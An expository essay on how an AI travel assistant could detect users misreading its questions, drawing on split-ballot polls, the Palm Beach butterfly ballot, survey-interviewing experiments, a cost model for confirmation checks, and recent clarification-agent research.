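A company with thousands of users can look for misreadings of "Do you mind a layover?" by splitting users into two groups at random and asking one group the question in different words. The groups should have about the same preferences, so a large difference between their answers probably comes from the wording. Collecting more answers to the original wording alone can't show whether 10% or 30% of users misread it.

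### Two polls with a double negative

In November 1992, the Roper Organization, an American polling firm, ran a survey for the American Jewish Committee that asked people whether it seemed possible or impossible to them "that the Nazi extermination of the Jews never happened". 22% chose "possible" and another 12% didn't know. Many people took the results at face value when they came out in April 1993, and the Los Angeles Times (1993) reported that Holocaust survivors such as Elie Wiesel were shocked.

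To affirm that the Holocaust happened, respondents had to say it was impossible that it never happened. Anyone who missed the "never" would say "possible" and appear to doubt that the Holocaust happened.

The Christian Science Monitor's *Setting the Record Straight On a Holocaust-Denial Poll* describes how the polling firm Gallup tested this explanation. Gallup asked half of its sample Roper's question and the other half a clearer one, then asked both halves how much they doubted that the Holocaust happened. Gallup found that the share of doubters was at most a fifth of what Roper's question had suggested.

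Roper repeated its survey in March 1994 and replaced only the faulty question. The new version asked whether it seemed possible that the extermination never happened, or whether respondents felt certain that it happened. The results below come from JTA's *New AJCommittee Poll Shows 1.1 Percent Deny Holocaust* (1994).

| Answer | 1992 wording | 1994 wording |
|---|---|---|
| Possible that it never happened | 22% | 1.1% |
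| Not sure | 12% | 8% |
| Impossible that it never happened (1992), or certain that it happened (1994) | 65% | 91% |

According to the analysts JTA cites, the double negative led some people to answer the opposite of what they meant, while others said "not sure" because they couldn't follow the question. Only the first group misread the question. The others didn't understand it, and their answers at least showed some sign of that.

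Roper's surveys were 16 months apart, which weakens the comparison. In that time, Holocaust museums opened in Washington and Los Angeles, *Schindler's List* reached cinemas, and respondents' general knowledge of the Holocaust improved. Some of the change could therefore be real. Gallup avoided this problem by testing both wordings in the same survey.

*The Perils of Double Negatives* (Mystery Pollster, 2006) describes a similar test that Gallup ran in March 2006. Gallup asked a random half of its sample about a bill to "prevent any foreign-owned company from owning cargo operations" at American seaports. It asked the other half about a bill to "allow only U.S. companies" to own them, which amounts to the same thing. The first version was favoured by 38% and the second by 68%. David Moore of Gallup suggested that some people listening on the phone had caught "foreign-owned companies" but missed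 "prevent", so they said "oppose" to mean that they opposed the companies, not the bill.

A strange result can also come from who answers. After an online poll in December 2023 suggested that Holocaust denial was common among young Americans, Pew Research Center asked the same questions of 5,140 adults it had recruited by more rigorous methods. It concluded that the original poll may have misled the public. A company that sees an odd answer from its users might need to compare both different wordings and different samples.

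### Estimating the misreading rate from two wordings

As before, let m be the share of users who misread the layover question and q the share who mind layovers. If y is the share who answer "Yes", then

y = m(1 − q) + (1 − m)q, which gives m = (y − q) / (1 − 2q).

The assistant knows y but not q. To find q, it can ask a random half of its users "Should I include flights with a stop?" instead. Suppose 70% of them say "Yes", so 30% want to avoid stops. With 34% saying "Yes" to the original question,

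m = (0.34 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.60) = 10%.

If 90% had said "Yes" to the new question, q would be 10% and m would be 30%. The answers to the second wording therefore show which of the two explanations is right.

The calculation still assumes that a misreading always reverses the answer and is equally common whatever people prefer. It also assumes that both questions ask about the same preference and that nobody misreads the second one. The last assumption is probably never quite true. If 5% of users misread the second question, the misreading rate for the original would be 14% instead of 10%.

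The test also needs many users. With 1,000 in each group, the 95% margin of error is about 9 percentage points, so if the estimate is 10%, the true rate could be from 1% to 19%. With 10,000 in each group, the margin falls to about 3 points. If exactly half of users mind layovers, no sample is large enough, because the mistakes in each direction cancel out and 50% say "Yes" however many people misread the question.

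Real polls show how much the formula's assumptions can matter. Among people who gave an opinion on the ports bill, 40% favoured the first version and 73% the second. The formula implies that 73% of these people misread the first version, which is hard to believe. Perhaps people who disliked foreign ownership were more likely to mishear the question. If they were the only ones who did, the misreading rate among everyone with an opinion would be 34%, the gap between the two results before rounding. This is the lowest rate that could explain the gap if the second version measured opinion correctly. But the phrase "only U.S. companies" may attract support by itself, so the second version may not have done so. Moore also doubted that either version gave the exact level of support, since a large majority had said elsewhere that they would let Great Britain own such operations.

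The Roper poll gives a steadier estimate. Among people who gave a definite answer, the share choosing "possible" fell from 25% to 1%, and the formula gives a misreading rate of 25%. The minimum possible rate is 24%, so the estimate depends little on who misread the question. When nearly everyone holds the same opinion, almost every misreading shifts the result in the same direction.

### The butterfly ballot

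The 2000 US presidential election produced a similar comparison by accident. In Palm Beach County, Florida, the ballot listed candidates on two facing pages with a single column of punch holes between them. The left page listed the Republican, George W. Bush, first and the Democrat, Al Gore, second. But the second hole belonged to Pat Buchanan of the Reform Party, who was listed first on the right page. A Gore supporter who read only the left page could easily punch the second hole and vote for Buchanan, while a Bush supporter who made the same mistake would still punch the correct hole.

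Wand, Shotts and colleagues (2001) tested whether this had happened in *The Butterfly Did It*. The county used the butterfly layout only for election-day voters, so the researchers could compare them with absentee voters. The researchers also had records of individual ballots, which showed how each person had voted for the Senate.

| Palm Beach County voters | Chose Buchanan on the butterfly ballot | Chose Buchanan on an absentee ballot |
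|---|---|---|
| All voters | 0.85% | 0.22% |
| Voted for the Democrat for the Senate | 1.02% | 0.17% |
| Voted for the Reform candidate for the Senate | 5.90% | 8.08% |

Democratic voters were six times as likely to choose Buchanan on the butterfly ballot as on absentee ballots, while supporters of his own party were slightly less likely to. We would expect this pattern from the layout. About 270,000 people voted for the Democratic Senate candidate on election day, so the difference of 0.85 percentage points in their rate of voting for Buchanan amounts to about 2,300 mistaken votes. Most Democratic Senate voters who used absentee ballots chose Gore, so Wand and colleagues conclude that the butterfly ballot cost him at least 2,000 votes, which is more than the 537 votes by which Bush won Florida and with it the presidency.

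Unlike Gallup's respondents, these voters weren't randomly assigned to groups. They chose whether to vote by absentee ballot, and those who did may have had different politics. Wand and colleagues therefore made the same comparison in Florida's other 66 counties and found no significant difference in Buchanan's share between the two kinds of ballot in any of them. They also used past votes and demographic data to predict Buchanan's result in 3,053 counties across the country. Palm Beach was the most extreme case, with 3,411 votes for Buchanan against a prediction of 438. In 1996, when the county didn't use a butterfly ballot, the Reform candidate received no such surplus.

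The national comparison alone would not have identified the cause. The second most extreme county was Jasper County, South Carolina, where one precinct with a faulty voting machine recorded 239 votes for Buchanan and one each for Bush and Gore. Elsewhere, groups of neighbouring counties had unusually high votes for him, probably because his campaign did well there. An AI company that looked only for unusual answers would have the same problem. A surge in requests for nonstop flights might come from a confusing question, a software fault or a week of storms at a major hub.

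The misreading rate in Palm Beach was below 1%, too low for Gallup to have detected with 500 people in each group. It was visible because so few people there wanted to vote for Buchanan. If the layout had moved 2,300 votes from Gore to Bush instead, each candidate's share would have changed by about half a percentage point, and the result might have looked normal.

### When a misunderstanding looks like a preference

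Economists often use the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure to measure how much an item is worth to its owner. The owner states the lowest price they would accept, and the experimenter draws a price at random. If the random price is higher, the owner sells at that price. Otherwise they keep the item. The owner does best by stating exactly what the item is worth to them.

Cason and Plott (2014), in *Misconceptions and Game Form Recognition*, tried this with a card that participants could exchange for $2. Someone who asks for $3 will keep the card if the random price is $2.50, missing out on 50 cents. Someone who asks for $1 might have to sell at $1.50. The right answer is therefore $2, whatever a person's tastes.

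Only 16.7% of the 245 participants named a price within five cents of the item's fixed value. After feedback and a second attempt, 31% did. The prices tended to be too high, and they depended on the upper limit, from $4 to $8, of the range from which the experimenter drew the random price. If the item had been a coffee mug, with no fixed value, the high prices might have suggested that people value things more once they own them, which many economists believe is a real preference.

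Cason and Plott argue that some participants misunderstood the rules and thought they would receive the price they had stated. Under that rule, asking for more than $2 makes sense. If the random price is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and U dollars, a person who asks for s dollars would expect to receive, on average,

s(1 − s/U) + 2(s/U).

This is highest when s = 1 + U/2, so the person should ask for $3 if the range ends at $4 and $5 if it ends at $8. A person who understands the rules should ask for $2 in both cases. Changing the range can therefore test for the misunderstanding, because it affects the best answer only for people who have the rules wrong.

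Later experiments confirmed the pattern but cast doubt on misunderstanding as the explanation. Bull, Courty and colleagues (2019), in *Failure of the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism in inexperienced subjects*, obtained broadly the same results, but the misunderstanding that explained them could not explain what people did in closely related tasks. Drichoutis, Palma and Feldman (2024), in *Incentives and Payment Mechanisms in Preference Elicitation*, repeated the card task as part of three experiments with more than 3,800 participants. The range still affected the prices, even though the researchers included worked examples, minimum reading times and attention checks. They doubt that misunderstanding was the main cause. Palma, Drichoutis and Horlick (2026), in *BDM mechanism design choice impact on valuation elicitation*, report another experiment in which average prices kept rising as the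 top of the range went up. A high maximum might make a high price seem reasonable, even to someone who knows the rules.

A similar dispute concerns gambling. *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity* (Oprea, 2024) found that people misjudge a sure payment in much the same way as a gamble if the payment is described in an equally complicated way, such as "10% of $25" instead of $2.50. Oprea took this as evidence that many apparent attitudes to risk are mistakes caused by complexity. A post on the blog Data Colada objects that the experiment confused people, since 75% made errors on the comprehension questions. Oprea replies that the critics overestimated the confusion and relied too much on the median. The full range of answers from people who made no errors looked similar to everyone else's.

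*When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of identifying mistaken choices about risk: looking for specific misconceptions, asking people how confident they were, and checking whether the same behaviour appeared in a related task with a right answer, much like the $2 card. The methods gave different results about which choices were mistakes. An AI company should therefore be cautious about explaining a strange pattern in its users' answers, even when it has good evidence that the question is causing the pattern.

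### Tests an AI provider could run

The simplest test is to show randomly chosen users a reworded question and compare the answers, as Gallup did. This is harder when a model writes each question on the spot, because few users see the same wording. The provider could fix the wording of common questions, or instruct the model to start some questions with "Do you mind" for one group of users and "Should I include" for another.

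Answers to two wordings of a question can conflict even when nobody has misread either one. Suppose 10% of users click "Yes" without reading the question. They will say "Yes" to both "Do you mind a layover?" and "Should I include flights with a stop?", and those answers conflict. Adding a clear question with the opposite polarity can distinguish misreading from clicking without reading. The table shows the share of "Yes" answers that each explanation predicts.

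| Explanation | "Do you mind a layover?" | "Should I include flights with a stop?" | "Should I leave out flights with a stop?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% misread "mind", and 30% mind layovers | 34% | 70% | 30% |
| 30% misread "mind", and 10% mind layovers | 34% | 90% | 10% |
| 10% click "Yes" without reading, and 27% of the rest mind layovers | 34% | 76% | 34% |

If users are misreading "mind", only the first question's result should differ from the others, whereas careless clicking should produce the same result for the first and third questions. With only the first two questions, the formula would have given a misreading rate of 19% when the actual cause was careless clicking.

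The provider can also ask the same users again later. Survey organisations reinterview households for a similar reason. The provider could give a random half the original question and the other half a new version. Suppose 6% of the first half change their minds and answer differently, while 15% of the second half contradict their earlier answer. The extra 9 points suggest that about 10% of users misread the original question every time they see it. Unlike the comparison of separate groups, this method works even if exactly half of users mind layovers.

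The provider can also look at what users do afterwards. If the layover question is confusing, more of the people who answer "Yes" should later bring back the one-stop flights or write "No, I meant that a stop is fine". Some would change their minds anyway after seeing the prices, so the provider needs to compare them with users who asked for nonstop flights in response to a clearer question. If 14% of the first group and 5% of the second reversed their choice, the 9-point difference would be a low estimate of the share of "Yes" answers that were misreadings, because some users never discover the mistake.

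All these tests look for misreading indirectly. A provider could also ask a small panel of people what they think each question means. It could model this on *Describing Deferred Acceptance and Strategyproofness to Participants* (2024), which randomly gave participants one of five descriptions of the same procedure for matching people with places, then tested their understanding and paid a bonus for correct first answers. A panel could show whether the new wording is clearer, which the two-wording estimate has to assume.

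A provider that tests many questions will get false alarms. If it compared 1,000 pairs of equally clear wordings at the usual 5% significance level, about 50 would seem to differ by chance. It should repeat the test with new users before it concludes that one wording is less clear.

### Why the method cannot identify the user

Of every 10,000 Democratic Senate voters who used the butterfly ballot, about 102 chose Buchanan. The absentee ballots suggest that 17 of them meant to and 85 didn't. But all 102 ballots had the same hole punched, and as Wand and colleagues point out, a recount can't show which voters chose a candidate they didn't want. Giving all those votes to Gore would have corrected most of the mistakes but overridden the people who supported Buchanan.

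A travel assistant is in the same position when it learns that 10% of users misread the layover question. It can drop the question and use the 10% figure to estimate how likely a single "Yes" is to come from a misreading, but it still doesn't know which users misread the question.

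## Checking back with the user

After asking "Do you mind a layover?", a travel assistant can add a check, a further turn to test whether the user understood the question as intended. Checks take up the user's time, and some work much better than others.

### Five forms of check

The table runs from the weakest form to the strongest. In each example, the user has just answered "Yes" to the layover question.

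| Form of check | Example | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the question | "Do you mind a layover?" | Any misreading that the same words cause again |
| Giving a definition | "A layover is any stop between flights, even a short one." | A mistake about some other word |
| Restating the answer | "So you'd rather not stop on the way?" | Users who agree without thinking |
| Stating the consequence | "I will hide every flight with a stop." | Users who don't read it |
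| Asking for the user's own words | "Which flights are you expecting to see?" | Misreadings that a vague reply conceals |

Repeating the question may help a user who skimmed it. A definition has to cover the part that the user misunderstood. If an AI asks "Do you mind a layover?" and the traveller misses the negative sense of "mind", explaining "layover" won't help. Restating the user's answer works better in new words, because the traveller could misread "So you do mind?" in the same way as the original question.

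When the assistant states what it will do as a result of an answer, users can compare that plan with what they want, without having to work out how they read the question. A traveller who meant that a stop was fine has an obvious reason to object when the assistant says it will hide every flight with a stop. The same approach suits the "approve and remember" button, because users may not understand from the label what they are about to allow. The assistant can state it as "I will delete files like this one without asking again."

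Doctors and nurses use the last form, which they call teach-back. After explaining a prescription, a nurse might ask the patient to describe how they will take the pills at home. A patient who mistakenly plans to take both pills at breakfast, instead of saving the second for the evening, could answer "Yes" to "Do you understand?", but describing the plan would reveal the mistake. Teach-back also takes the most effort, so it doesn't suit simple confirmations such as a choice of seat.

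### What interviewers gain by clarifying

Survey researchers have long disagreed about whether interviewers should clarify their questions. In a strictly standardised interview, the interviewer reads each question exactly as written and leaves its meaning to the respondent. If someone asks for help, the interviewer can repeat the question or say "Whatever it means to you." This is supposed to stop interviewers from influencing the answers. In a conversational interview, the interviewer reads the same question but can then clarify it in whatever words are needed. Schober, Conrad and Fricker (2004) point out that interviewers may have to use different words with different people to ask them all the same thing.

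Conrad and Schober's *How Interviewers' Conversational Flexibility Affects the Accuracy of Survey Data* describes an experiment that compared the two styles and was published in full in 1997. Professional interviewers conducted 43 telephone interviews with people in a laboratory, using 12 questions from government surveys. As in Schober and Bloom's later interviews, respondents answered from documents about fictional people. Half of the cases were hard. For example, a respondent had to say how many half bathrooms a house had when one small room contained a single fixture. The official definition requires two fixtures, so the room doesn't count.

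| Interview style | Correct on easy cases | Correct on hard cases | Median length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standardised | 97% | 28% | 3.41 minutes |
| Conversational | 98% | 87% | 11.47 minutes |

Respondents got 72% of the hard cases wrong in standardised interviews and 13% wrong in conversational ones. Clarification therefore prevented about

(87 − 28) / (100 − 28) ≈ 82%

of the errors on hard cases, but the interviews took more than three times as long.

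The interviewers couldn't see the respondents' documents, so they didn't know which cases were hard. Conrad and Schober report that the interviewers still gave information in 90% of the hard cases, including 51% in which nobody had asked for it, and in only 3% of the easy ones. Other figures cast doubt on whether the interviewers were this good at detecting hard cases. Conrad and Schober also report that the interviewers gave explicit information on two-thirds of all questions, but 90% of the hard half and 3% of the easy half would come to only about 47%. *When and How Should Survey Interviewers Clarify Question Meaning?*, by Schober, Conrad and Fricker, adds that these interviewers spent a lot of time discussing easy cases. Much of the gain may have come from explaining nearly everything.

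Schober and colleagues then tested three styles between the two extremes, with 66 new respondents. Two groups of interviewers clarified a question only when respondents explicitly asked, one reading from a script and the other free to use their own words. A third group read from the script but could also clarify without being asked. Interviews in all three styles took between 7.4 and 7.8 minutes, and their accuracy fell between that of the original two styles. Across the five styles, accuracy on hard cases rose by about 7 percentage points for each extra minute.

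Among the groups that received clarification, answers were more accurate when interviewers could offer it unasked, as one would expect if some respondents had misread the question and saw no reason to ask. The content of the clarification also mattered. In 26 cases, interviewers read out only parts of the definition that were irrelevant to the respondent's situation. About 40% of answers were then correct, not much better than the 27% without clarification.

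### The same questions, asked twice

Questions about people's own lives might produce fewer hard cases than an experiment designed to include them. Conrad and Schober tested this with 227 people across the United States in *Clarifying Question Meaning in a Household Telephone Survey* (2000). Interviewers phoned each person twice, about a week apart, and asked the same ten questions about their home and recent purchases both times. The first interview was standardised for everyone. The second was standardised for 118 people and conversational for the other 109.

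| Measure | Standardised second interview | Conversational second interview |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that differed from the first interview | 11.0% | 21.8% |
| Listed purchases that met the official definitions | 57% | 95% |
| Median length | 5 minutes | 9 minutes |

In the first interviews, 57% of the listed purchases had also met the definitions, so asking the same question again changed one answer in nine without making the purchases any more likely to fit them. This gives little support for repeating the question, the weakest form of check, though asking again after a week isn't quite the same as asking again at once.

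One respondent said that five people lived in her home, then mentioned a sister at college who came back for the summer. The interviewer, who was following standardised rules, asked how many people she would say lived there, and she said five again. A week later, another interviewer explained that the question left out people away at school, and she changed her answer to four. She had raised the problem in the first interview, but the rules prevented the interviewer from resolving it.

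The purchase questions also show why it helps to ask people to answer in their own words. Anyone who answered "Yes" then had to list what they had bought, and in the first interviews 43% of the listed items shouldn't have counted. For example, many people included their phone bills when asked about "telephone or telephone accessories". Interviewers couldn't have spotted these mistakes from the "Yes" alone. They asked for details only after a "Yes", so the lists couldn't show who had wrongly said "No".

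Conrad and Schober had no receipts or other records to check the answers against. They also told people in the conversational group that official definitions might differ from their own and encouraged them to ask for help, which may account for part of the effect. But the changes mostly went in the right direction. When people in that group switched a purchase answer from "Yes" to "No", only 21% of the purchases they dropped had been valid, compared with 52% in the standardised group.

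The researchers transcribed a sample of 35 pairs of interviews to see when interviewers had intervened. In the conversational interviews, respondents asked for clarification on 6 of 165 questions. Interviewers clarified 143 of the 165, 73 of them right after reading the question and before hearing an answer. In 108 of those 143 cases, the respondent gave the same answer as in the first interview. *Interviewer-respondent interactions in conversational and standardized interviewing*, which analyses 111 recorded interviews in Germany, also finds that conversational interviewers clarified questions when respondents showed no sign of confusion.

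So these interviewers were mostly preventing misreadings rather than detecting them. An assistant could often do the same by asking a better question. Conrad and Schober found 139 misunderstandings about moving expenses, and in 130 of them people counted either their own travel costs or the cost of moving themselves. A few more words in the question could have ruled out both. But for household furniture, people's mistakes involved 23 of the 26 parts of the definition, and a question that covered them all would be too long to follow.

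Twelve studies have compared the two styles, in different languages and ways of interviewing. Conversational interviewing consistently made answers more accurate without increasing the differences between interviewers, though it generally took longer. Most of the questions were about facts, and Conrad and Schober warned in 2000 that explaining an opinion question might influence the answer. Hubbard and colleagues have since found that the benefits extend to opinion questions. The warning still matters for an assistant, because a question about layovers is about the user's preference, and an explanation like "A layover means waiting around in an airport" would push people towards avoiding one.

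### When people confirm the wrong thing

A user who says "Yes" to the layover question without much thought may do the same when the assistant asks, "Is that right?" In *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing*, Barari, Angbazo and colleagues (2026) provide evidence of how often this happens. They randomly assigned 1,800 people to three versions of an online chat survey in July 2024. One version had no follow-up questions. In another, a chatbot asked people to say more or to make their answers more relevant.

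In the version with confirmations, the chatbot sorted each open-ended answer into a category and asked whether it had understood. If someone named expensive groceries as the country's most important problem, the chatbot might say it had interpreted this as the cost of living and offer "Yes" and "No" buttons. Three people later coded 100 answers to each question by hand. The table shows how often respondents and these coders accepted the chatbot's categories.

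| Question | Respondents accepted the category | Coders accepted the category |
|---|---|---|
| Most important national problem | 96% | 80% |
| Whether the economy is doing well | 96% | 91% |
| Reason for that view | 96% | 67% |
| Preferred news source | 93% | 61% |
| Occupation | 92% | 78% |

On average, respondents accepted about 95% of the chatbot's categories and coders about 75%. If the coders were right, a quarter of the categories were wrong and respondents rejected at most a fifth of those. The coders may have made some mistakes, since respondents know best what they meant. But respondents chose "None of the above" less than 5% of the time, while the coders applied it to 10% to 40% of answers. Barari and colleagues conclude that respondents tended to agree with the chatbot even when it was wrong.

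The chatbot was checking its own understanding of the person rather than the person's understanding of its question, but people's habit of agreeing would undermine both kinds of check. The chatbot used a model derived from GPT-3. A current model would probably choose fewer wrong categories, but people wouldn't be any better at rejecting the ones that remained.

Barari and colleagues suggest showing the chatbot's category as the suggested choice in a list, so that people see the alternatives. For the layover question, an assistant could offer "Hide flights with a stop" and "Show all flights" instead of "Is that right?" The user then has to pick an outcome and can't just agree. It would be best not to select either option in advance, since some people would leave it selected.

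### When a check is worth its cost

Checking every answer would be tedious, and checking none would leave every silent misreading in place. Let p be the probability that the user misread the question, L the loss if the assistant acts on the misreading, s the chance that a check reveals and corrects it, and c the cost of the check to the user. A check is worthwhile when

p × s × L > c, or p > c / (sL).

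Suppose that acting on a misreading costs the user 40 times as much as answering one more question, so L = 40 and c = 1. If the check works 80% of the time, the threshold is

1 / (0.8 × 40) ≈ 3%.

The 80% figure is close to the share of errors that conversational interviewers prevented on hard cases, though a single line of text might do worse than a trained interviewer. The rule can use the probabilities worked out earlier for the layover question. When 10% of users misread the question and 30% mind layovers, a "Yes" has a 21% chance of being a misreading. Checking it reduces the expected loss by 0.21 × 0.8 × 40, or about 6.7, while the check itself adds a loss of 1.

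A "No" in the same group has a 5% chance of being a misreading, which is also above the 3% threshold. But the loss is probably smaller, because someone who minds layovers and gets the full list can still choose a nonstop flight. If the loss is only 5, the threshold rises to 25%, and the assistant should accept the "No" without checking.

The threshold depends heavily on how well the check works. If users reject only a fifth of wrong statements, as in the survey by Barari and colleagues, s falls to 0.2 and the threshold rises to 12.5%. A check that repeats the confusing words could do even worse. People who skimmed the first question are also the most likely to skim the second, so an assistant shouldn't assume a check works as well for them as for everyone else.

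Checks can also create errors. A traveller who really does mind layovers might see "Should I hide flights with a stop?", take it for a question about showing them, and answer "No". Let f be the chance that a check turns a correct answer into a wrong one. The rule becomes

p × s × L > c + (1 − p) × f × L.

With f at 2% and the other numbers as before, the threshold rises from about 3% to 5.5%. The assistant may also get two conflicting answers and have no way to tell which is right. Repeating both questions would make this worse. Instead, the assistant could state the consequence of each choice and ask the user to pick one, or leave all the flights visible, which does little harm whichever answer was right.

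The interview experiments suggest that such errors are uncommon when the explanation is good. In 6% of the cases where interviewers in the 1997 experiment gave explicit information, the information was accurate but the respondent still answered wrongly. In another 3%, both the information and the answer were wrong. These figures include people who would have been wrong anyway, so they don't give a value for f, but they show that people can answer wrongly even after an accurate explanation.

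The rule can also help an assistant choose between forms of check. Suppose, purely for illustration, that stating the consequence costs 1 and works 80% of the time, while teach-back costs 5 and works 95% of the time. The extra effort of teach-back is worthwhile when

p × (0.95 − 0.80) × L > 5 − 1.

For the flight search, where L is 40, teach-back is worthwhile only if p exceeds 67%. If the assistant is about to delete a company's files and L is 4,000, p has to exceed only 0.7%. Teach-back therefore makes sense for rare and serious decisions, even when the user has probably understood.

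At the other extreme, the assistant can state a consequence without asking for a reply. It might put "14 flights with a stop hidden. Show them" above the results. If reading this counts as a loss of 0.1 to the user and half of those who misread the question notice it, the threshold is 0.1 / (0.5 × 40), or 0.5%. The assistant could therefore show such a line after almost every answer that removes options. DIALOGOS similarly repeated a caller's destination while asking the next question. The line also lets the user bring back the one-stop flights. It isn't enough for a purchase or a deletion, because the user may read it too late to prevent the damage.

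### The cost of asking too often

The rule treats c as fixed, but the tenth check in a conversation is likely to annoy people more than the first. People may also start to click through without reading, which lowers s. Both effects raise the threshold, so a check that makes sense by itself may not make sense after many others. An assistant can reduce both effects by combining related checks. Before it books a trip, it could state that it will buy a nonstop ticket for two adults with no bags, instead of confirming each detail separately.

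The evidence on annoyance is mixed. In the typed survey described earlier, people gave lower ratings when definitions appeared without their asking. In the survey by Barari and colleagues, requests to say more raised the average length from three minutes to six and made people slightly less satisfied. The confirmation questions had no detectable effect on ratings of the experience. But the survey was short and the chatbot could ask at most one follow-up per question, so it tried people's patience less than a day's work with an assistant would.

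It isn't clear whether the confirmations drove people away. Barari and colleagues report 88 dropouts in the group with confirmations and 43 in the group without follow-ups, but when they analysed each question, they found no increase in dropouts from confirmations. Conrad and Schober found no significant difference in the share of people who took part in the second interview, which was 82.9% for the conversational style and 89.7% for the standardised one. But everyone in their study had already agreed to two interviews, so they may have been unusually patient.

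### Agents that calculate the value of a question

Some recent AI agents use a similar rule to decide whether to ask a question at all. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, describe a system called REVOIR. It lists several things that the user might want and gives each a probability. It then simulates the user's answer to a possible question, updates the probabilities and estimates how much better its next action would be. It asks only if

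V(ask) > V(act),

where both values allow for the user's time and effort. On a set of simulated cooking tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the user's hidden preferences when it had examples of other users. A model trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, train an agent to estimate this value from experience. During training, the agent reaches a point in a task and tries it both ways, several times each: asking about some detail first, and carrying on by itself. The difference in average results is the value of the question,

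g = Q(ask) − V(continue),

and a second, smaller program learns to predict it. In use, the agent asks the most valuable question available if the predicted value is above zero. If two flights are with the same airline but arrive at different times, asking which airline the user prefers is worthless, while asking about a deadline could settle the choice. On a set of travel tasks, CLEAT scored 63.7%, compared with 50.5% for the best alternative.

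Neither system accounts for misread questions. REVOIR's simulated users know what they meant and have instructions to answer accordingly or say that the question is irrelevant. In one test, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues had them act inattentive 20% of the time, brushing off the question with replies such as "Just go with your best guess." REVOIR coped well with these replies, but they visibly contain no preference, whereas a "Yes" to a misread question looks like a valid answer.

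In CLEAT, the simulated user's reply depends on their goal, the conversation so far and the detail the agent is asking about. A separate step turns that detail into a question, but Huang and colleagues' formal model of the reply doesn't include the question's wording. "Do you mind a layover?" and "Should I hide flights with a stop?" ask for the same detail, so the model would treat them as the same question.

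*AInterviewer* (Gårdhus, Vitsakis and colleagues, 2026), a platform for interviews conducted by language models, has a similar gap. Researchers can tell the system to reword a question to resolve a misunderstanding, but none of the three classifiers that decide what happens next detects misunderstandings. They check whether the person has already answered the question, has refused to answer, or has had enough follow-ups.

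It would be fairly simple to add misreadings to REVOIR's calculation. Let θ be what the user wants, a the answer, r₀ the intended reading and r₁ the wrong one. If a share m of users misread the question, the probability of an answer is

p(a | θ) = (1 − m) × p(a | r₀, θ) + m × p(a | r₁, θ).

An agent that assumes m is zero will treat "Yes" as certain, so a second question about layovers has no value. If m is 10% and 30% of users mind layovers, the agent would be only 79% sure that the user objects to a stop. With the loss values given earlier, acting at once has an expected loss of 0.21 × 40, or about 8.4. A check reduces this to about 1.7 and adds 1 for the extra question, so the agent would check without needing a separate rule. Finding m for each question is the hard part, and it requires data from real users.

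CLEAT could learn something similar if its simulated users sometimes misread questions. The agent would then get worse results after confusing questions, which would lower the measured value of those questions. Huang and colleagues would also have to let the agent choose the wording, because a fixed program currently writes the question. How well the agent learned would depend on how closely the simulated mistakes matched real ones. If simulated users misread at random while real users overlook words like "not", the agent would learn to check the wrong answers.

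REVOIR allows one kind of repair, in which it acts and lets the user correct the result. With a small language model and the loosest limits on message length, it asked 5.57 questions per conversation when its first answer was final. When users could correct it, it asked 2.58 and received 1.27 corrections. Relying on corrections makes sense when they take little effort and the user will notice the problem. The simulated users compared every answer with what they had meant, but real users may not, so an assistant that relies on corrections should say what it has left out.

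## Measuring whether a system notices

To test whether an AI assistant notices misreadings, researchers need users who misread its questions. As of early December 2026, no published benchmark appears to include such users. The closest benchmarks test related skills, such as accepting a correction or deciding when to ask a question.

### When the user corrects the assistant

*No that's not what I meant* (Balaraman, Eshghi and colleagues, 2023) introduced REPAIR-QA, the first large dataset of third-position repairs in conversations with a question-answering system. In these repairs, the user corrects the system after it misunderstands them. For example, a user asks for the name of the princess in *Frozen*, and the system says Elsa. The user replies, "no I mean the name of the younger sister", and the system should then say Anna.

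The researchers started with questions that have two meanings. They showed crowd workers each question, an answer to the wrong meaning and a hint about the right one, and asked for two ways of correcting the system. This produced 6,610 corrections for 3,305 questions. The wrong answers were originally just names, dates and the like, which didn't show how the system had understood the question, so the researchers expanded them into full sentences. An assistant that receives a one-word answer from a user doesn't have a full sentence to show how the user understood its question.

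They then tested GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. After a correction, its answer exactly matched the one it gave to a clearly worded version of the question only 11.7% of the time, or 31.9% if its prompt included ten examples of corrections. GPT-3 is long out of date, but researchers could still use the dataset with the roles reversed. The assistant would ask the ambiguous question, the user would give the wrong answer, and the assistant would have to write the "No, I mean" correction itself. Researchers would need to add users who had understood the question, since otherwise an assistant could get a perfect score by correcting everyone.

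Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026), in *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, tested how five models respond when a user doubts their answers. The models tried 2,511 math problems that had a solution and 2,600 that didn't. The researchers then challenged each answer in three ways: asking "Are you sure?", asking whether the model was sure of its specific answer, or suggesting that the answer should be 36, which was never correct. The table shows the results for the solvable problems, with ranges covering the three kinds of challenge.

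| Model | Correct answers it kept | Wrong answers it corrected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.2–99.5% | About 5–10% |
| Phi-4 | 97.0–99.7% | About 5–10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.0–98.3% | 11.8–23.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 63.1–92.2% | Up to 62.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 56.6–69.1% | 62–70% |

DeepSeek's model corrected most of its mistakes but also abandoned between 31% and 43% of its correct answers. GPT-4o rarely did either. These models are no longer the latest, but any test of detection involves the same trade-off. An assistant that doubts every user will catch every misreading, so a test must also measure how often the assistant doubts users who understood the question.

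### Conversation logs and answers after clarification

*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025) studies grounding failures in logs of people's conversations with AI and provides a benchmark of 1,740 tasks. A language model labelled acts in the conversations, including asking for clarification, repairing a misunderstanding, reformulating a request and going on to the next turn. If a user misread a question and nobody noticed, the model would presumably label this as going on to the next turn. The logs can therefore show how often people try to fix a problem, but not how many problems they miss. The labelling was also imperfect, with an average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.75 in a check on 30 conversations. Only ten of the labelled acts in that check were repairs.

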